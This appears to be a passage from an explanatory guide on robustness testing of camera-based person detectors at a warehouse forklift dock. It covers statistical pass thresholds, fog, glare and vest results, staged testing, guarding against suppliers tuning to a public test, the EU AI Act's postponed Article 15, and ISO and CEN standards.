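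Supplier A can't assume that taking many pictures of each person will make up for misses in low sun, because the same glare covers the same part of the picture from one frame to the next. The chance of five misses in a row would be 0.084⁵, or about 0.0004%, only if the misses were independent. For the same reason, the 1,000 pictures have to come from 1,000 separate occasions.

Because a model has to pass all eight conditions, a good model has more chances to fail by bad luck, which is another reason to use large samples. The added conditions don't make it easier to pass by luck.

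### Severity, real fog and confidence

The table shows only the densest fog, in which B missed 2.7% of people. The full results also include the two milder levels, in which B missed 1.1% and 1.6%. This steady rise suggests that the severity scale works as intended. If mild fog had caused more misses than dense fog, the testers would have to look for a mistake in the program.

Because the fog is artificial and B trained on it, the testers also collect 120 photographs of people in real fog over the autumn. B misses four, or 3.3%, with an interval from 0.9% to 8.3%. That range is compatible with both the artificial-fog result and a failure, so the report should call B's pass in fog provisional and give a date for the next check.

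Other results don't affect the pass mark but do affect how the warehouse uses the system:

- Instability: how often a model's answer switches between neighbouring frames, since a forklift that keeps stopping and starting will tempt staff to turn the camera off.
- Calibration: whether low confidence gives a warning. Suppose A was more than 95% confident that the area was empty in 60 of its 84 low-sun misses. A rule that stops the forklift whenever A is unsure would have caught only the other 24.
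- Groups of people: on dry nights, B missed 3 of 600 people in reflective vests and 14 of 400 without one.

In the last result, B misses 3.5% of people without vests, and the interval reaches 5.8%. B still passes because the rule didn't cover vests, but its good result at night depends partly on what people wear. Visiting lorry drivers may not have a vest. The warehouse can require one, or it can add people without vests to the rule before the next test.

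The report ends with a list of the conditions that nobody tested. At this dock they include snow, a dirty lens, a failed lamp, people crouching and people half hidden by pallets. *RoboStressBench*, by Wu and colleagues, suggests several more, such as mirror-like surfaces, objects cut off by the edge of the frame, and dark objects that blend into a dark background. If the report leaves snow off this list, a reader may assume that the camera can handle it.

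### Keeping the cost down

Computing time is seldom the main obstacle to testing a small detector this thoroughly. Becker and colleagues' benchmark applies 59 kinds of degradation at five severities to 5,000 images, which produces almost 1.5 million test images. A detector that processes 100 images per second would need about four hours. VLMs are slower and more expensive to run. *VLM-RobustBench* needs about 189,000 answers from each model, even though it uses only a fifth of the questions in each benchmark it draws on.

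People's time is usually more expensive, because someone has to take and label the real photographs. Checking the artificial ones takes comparatively little time. Hu and colleagues calculate that 5,000 views of 0.2 seconds each take about 17 minutes per alteration, not counting instructions, breaks and sanity checks.

Testing in stages saves much of the labour. The dock's testers could start with 100 pictures per condition. If a model misses nobody, the upper end of its interval is 3.6%, which is below the 5% limit, so the condition needs no more pictures. If it misses anyone, they collect 1,000 new pictures and judge the model by those. This adds little risk, because a model that really misses 5% of people has only a 0.6% chance (0.95¹⁰⁰) of passing the first stage.

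Testers can also begin with the strongest severity and test the milder ones less thoroughly if the model passes. They shouldn't skip the milder ones altogether, because in *VLM-RobustBench* glass blur did more harm at the low setting than at the high one.

Testing continues after the camera goes into use. ISO's draft requires organisations to collect new data regularly and apply the same thresholds to it, more often where the risk is higher. For the dock, a monthly sample of 100 pictures might be enough to detect a change such as a moved lamp.

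### Preventing suppliers from tuning to the test

Once a test suite is public, developers can train on its corruptions or very similar ones. Scores then rise faster than robustness, as the comparison of ImageNet-C with ImageNet-C-bar showed for augmentation methods.

The warehouse can limit this by holding back part of the test. Suppliers need to know all the operating conditions so they can prepare for them, but they don't need to see the test pictures. For the artificial tests, the warehouse can also keep one or two types of corruption secret, such as condensation on the lens or flicker from a lamp. If a model does well on the published corruptions and badly on the secret ones, its developers may have tuned it to the published ones. Testers should first run an ordinary model on both sets to check whether the secret corruptions are harder.

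Keeping the test images secret makes the test hard for outsiders to check. Testers can partly address this by publishing a cryptographic hash beforehand, a short code calculated from the test files that changes if anyone alters them. When the testers retire and release the images, anyone can confirm that they are the originals by recalculating the hash.

Even if the test pictures stay secret, a supplier that submits enough versions may pass by luck. A model that truly misses 5% of people in low sun has up to a 2.5% chance of passing that condition by luck. If a supplier submits 20 such models and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is as high as 40%. The report should therefore give the number of versions each supplier submitted, and the testers should test the final version on new pictures.

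A secret test can detect tuning to particular pictures or corruptions, but if it leaves out low sun, it won't reveal A's weakness any more than a public test would.

### Systems that use a commercial VLM

Some suppliers will send the camera's pictures to a commercial VLM instead of training a detector. They can't keep a copy of such a model, so the report has to give its exact version, the date of the test, the wording of the question and the resolution of the pictures they sent.

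OpenAI, Google and Anthropic publish test results when they release new models. A result is direct evidence about performance at the dock only if it comes from degraded pictures and the kind and strength of the degradation are named. A high score on charts or clear photographs measures only clean-image accuracy.

Independent tests can help, but they go out of date quickly. Wu and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 on badly lit pictures, and OpenAI and Google have both released newer models since. *Humanity's First Exam* includes GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2, but its pictures aren't degraded. A supplier who wants to use one of these models should test it on the dock's own pictures, and repeat the test whenever the developer replaces the model.

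### What the law requires

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act legally requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness and to perform consistently throughout their lives. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, suppliers must also declare the level of accuracy, and how they measured it, in the instructions for use. The article sets no numerical limit and does not explicitly require a separate figure for each operating condition, so it is unclear whether a clean-image score would be enough.

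Article 15 doesn't apply yet. It was due to take effect for many systems on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it because the supporting standards were late. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as certain kinds of biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products under the safety laws in Annex I. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly.

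The dock camera has a different legal position. Its purpose is to prevent injuries, so it fits the regulation's definition of a safety component. But the same regulation moved machinery to a part of Annex I where only a few of the AI Act's articles apply, and Article 15 isn't among them. The Commission must instead add matching requirements for high-risk AI to the EU's Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP, a French body that works on occupational risks, notes that no harmonised AI standards exist under the Machinery Regulation yet but that its essential health and safety requirements still apply. (Manufacturers who follow a harmonised standard can presume that they comply with the law it covers.)

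### What the standards recommend

ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or a contract makes them compulsory. The 24029 series on the robustness of neural networks has three parts so far. The first, from ISO (2021), is an overview. The second, from ISO (2023), covers formal methods, which can prove mathematically that a network's answer stays the same for every change within a defined range. The third, the draft on statistical testing, is closest to the kind of report described here. ISO lists it as under development, with voting on the draft closed.

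The draft's requirement that testers "shall" set a threshold binds only those who want to claim that they follow the standard. The draft gives no number, so testers have to derive one from the task, the place and existing good practice. This is sensible, because a 5% miss rate might be tolerable for a forklift with a second sensor but would be far too high for one without. However, readers would learn little from "tested to the standard" unless the supplier published the threshold.

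European standards are less far along. CEN's *prEN 18281* (2026), a draft from one of Europe's standards bodies, defines measures for computer vision, including calibration error. CEN lists the standard's publication date as March 2027. The draft warns that these measures alone don't guarantee stable performance in all operating conditions. Work on a separate standard for robustness began on 4 August 2026, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page from Germany's standards body. In the meantime, AESIA, the Spanish agency that supervises AI, offers an advisory guide to robustness.

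Road vehicles have their own voluntary documents. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as glare that a working camera can't handle, and ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI in vehicles more broadly. Model A's low-sun failure is the kind of hazard ISO 21448 describes, although neither document was written for warehouse forklifts.
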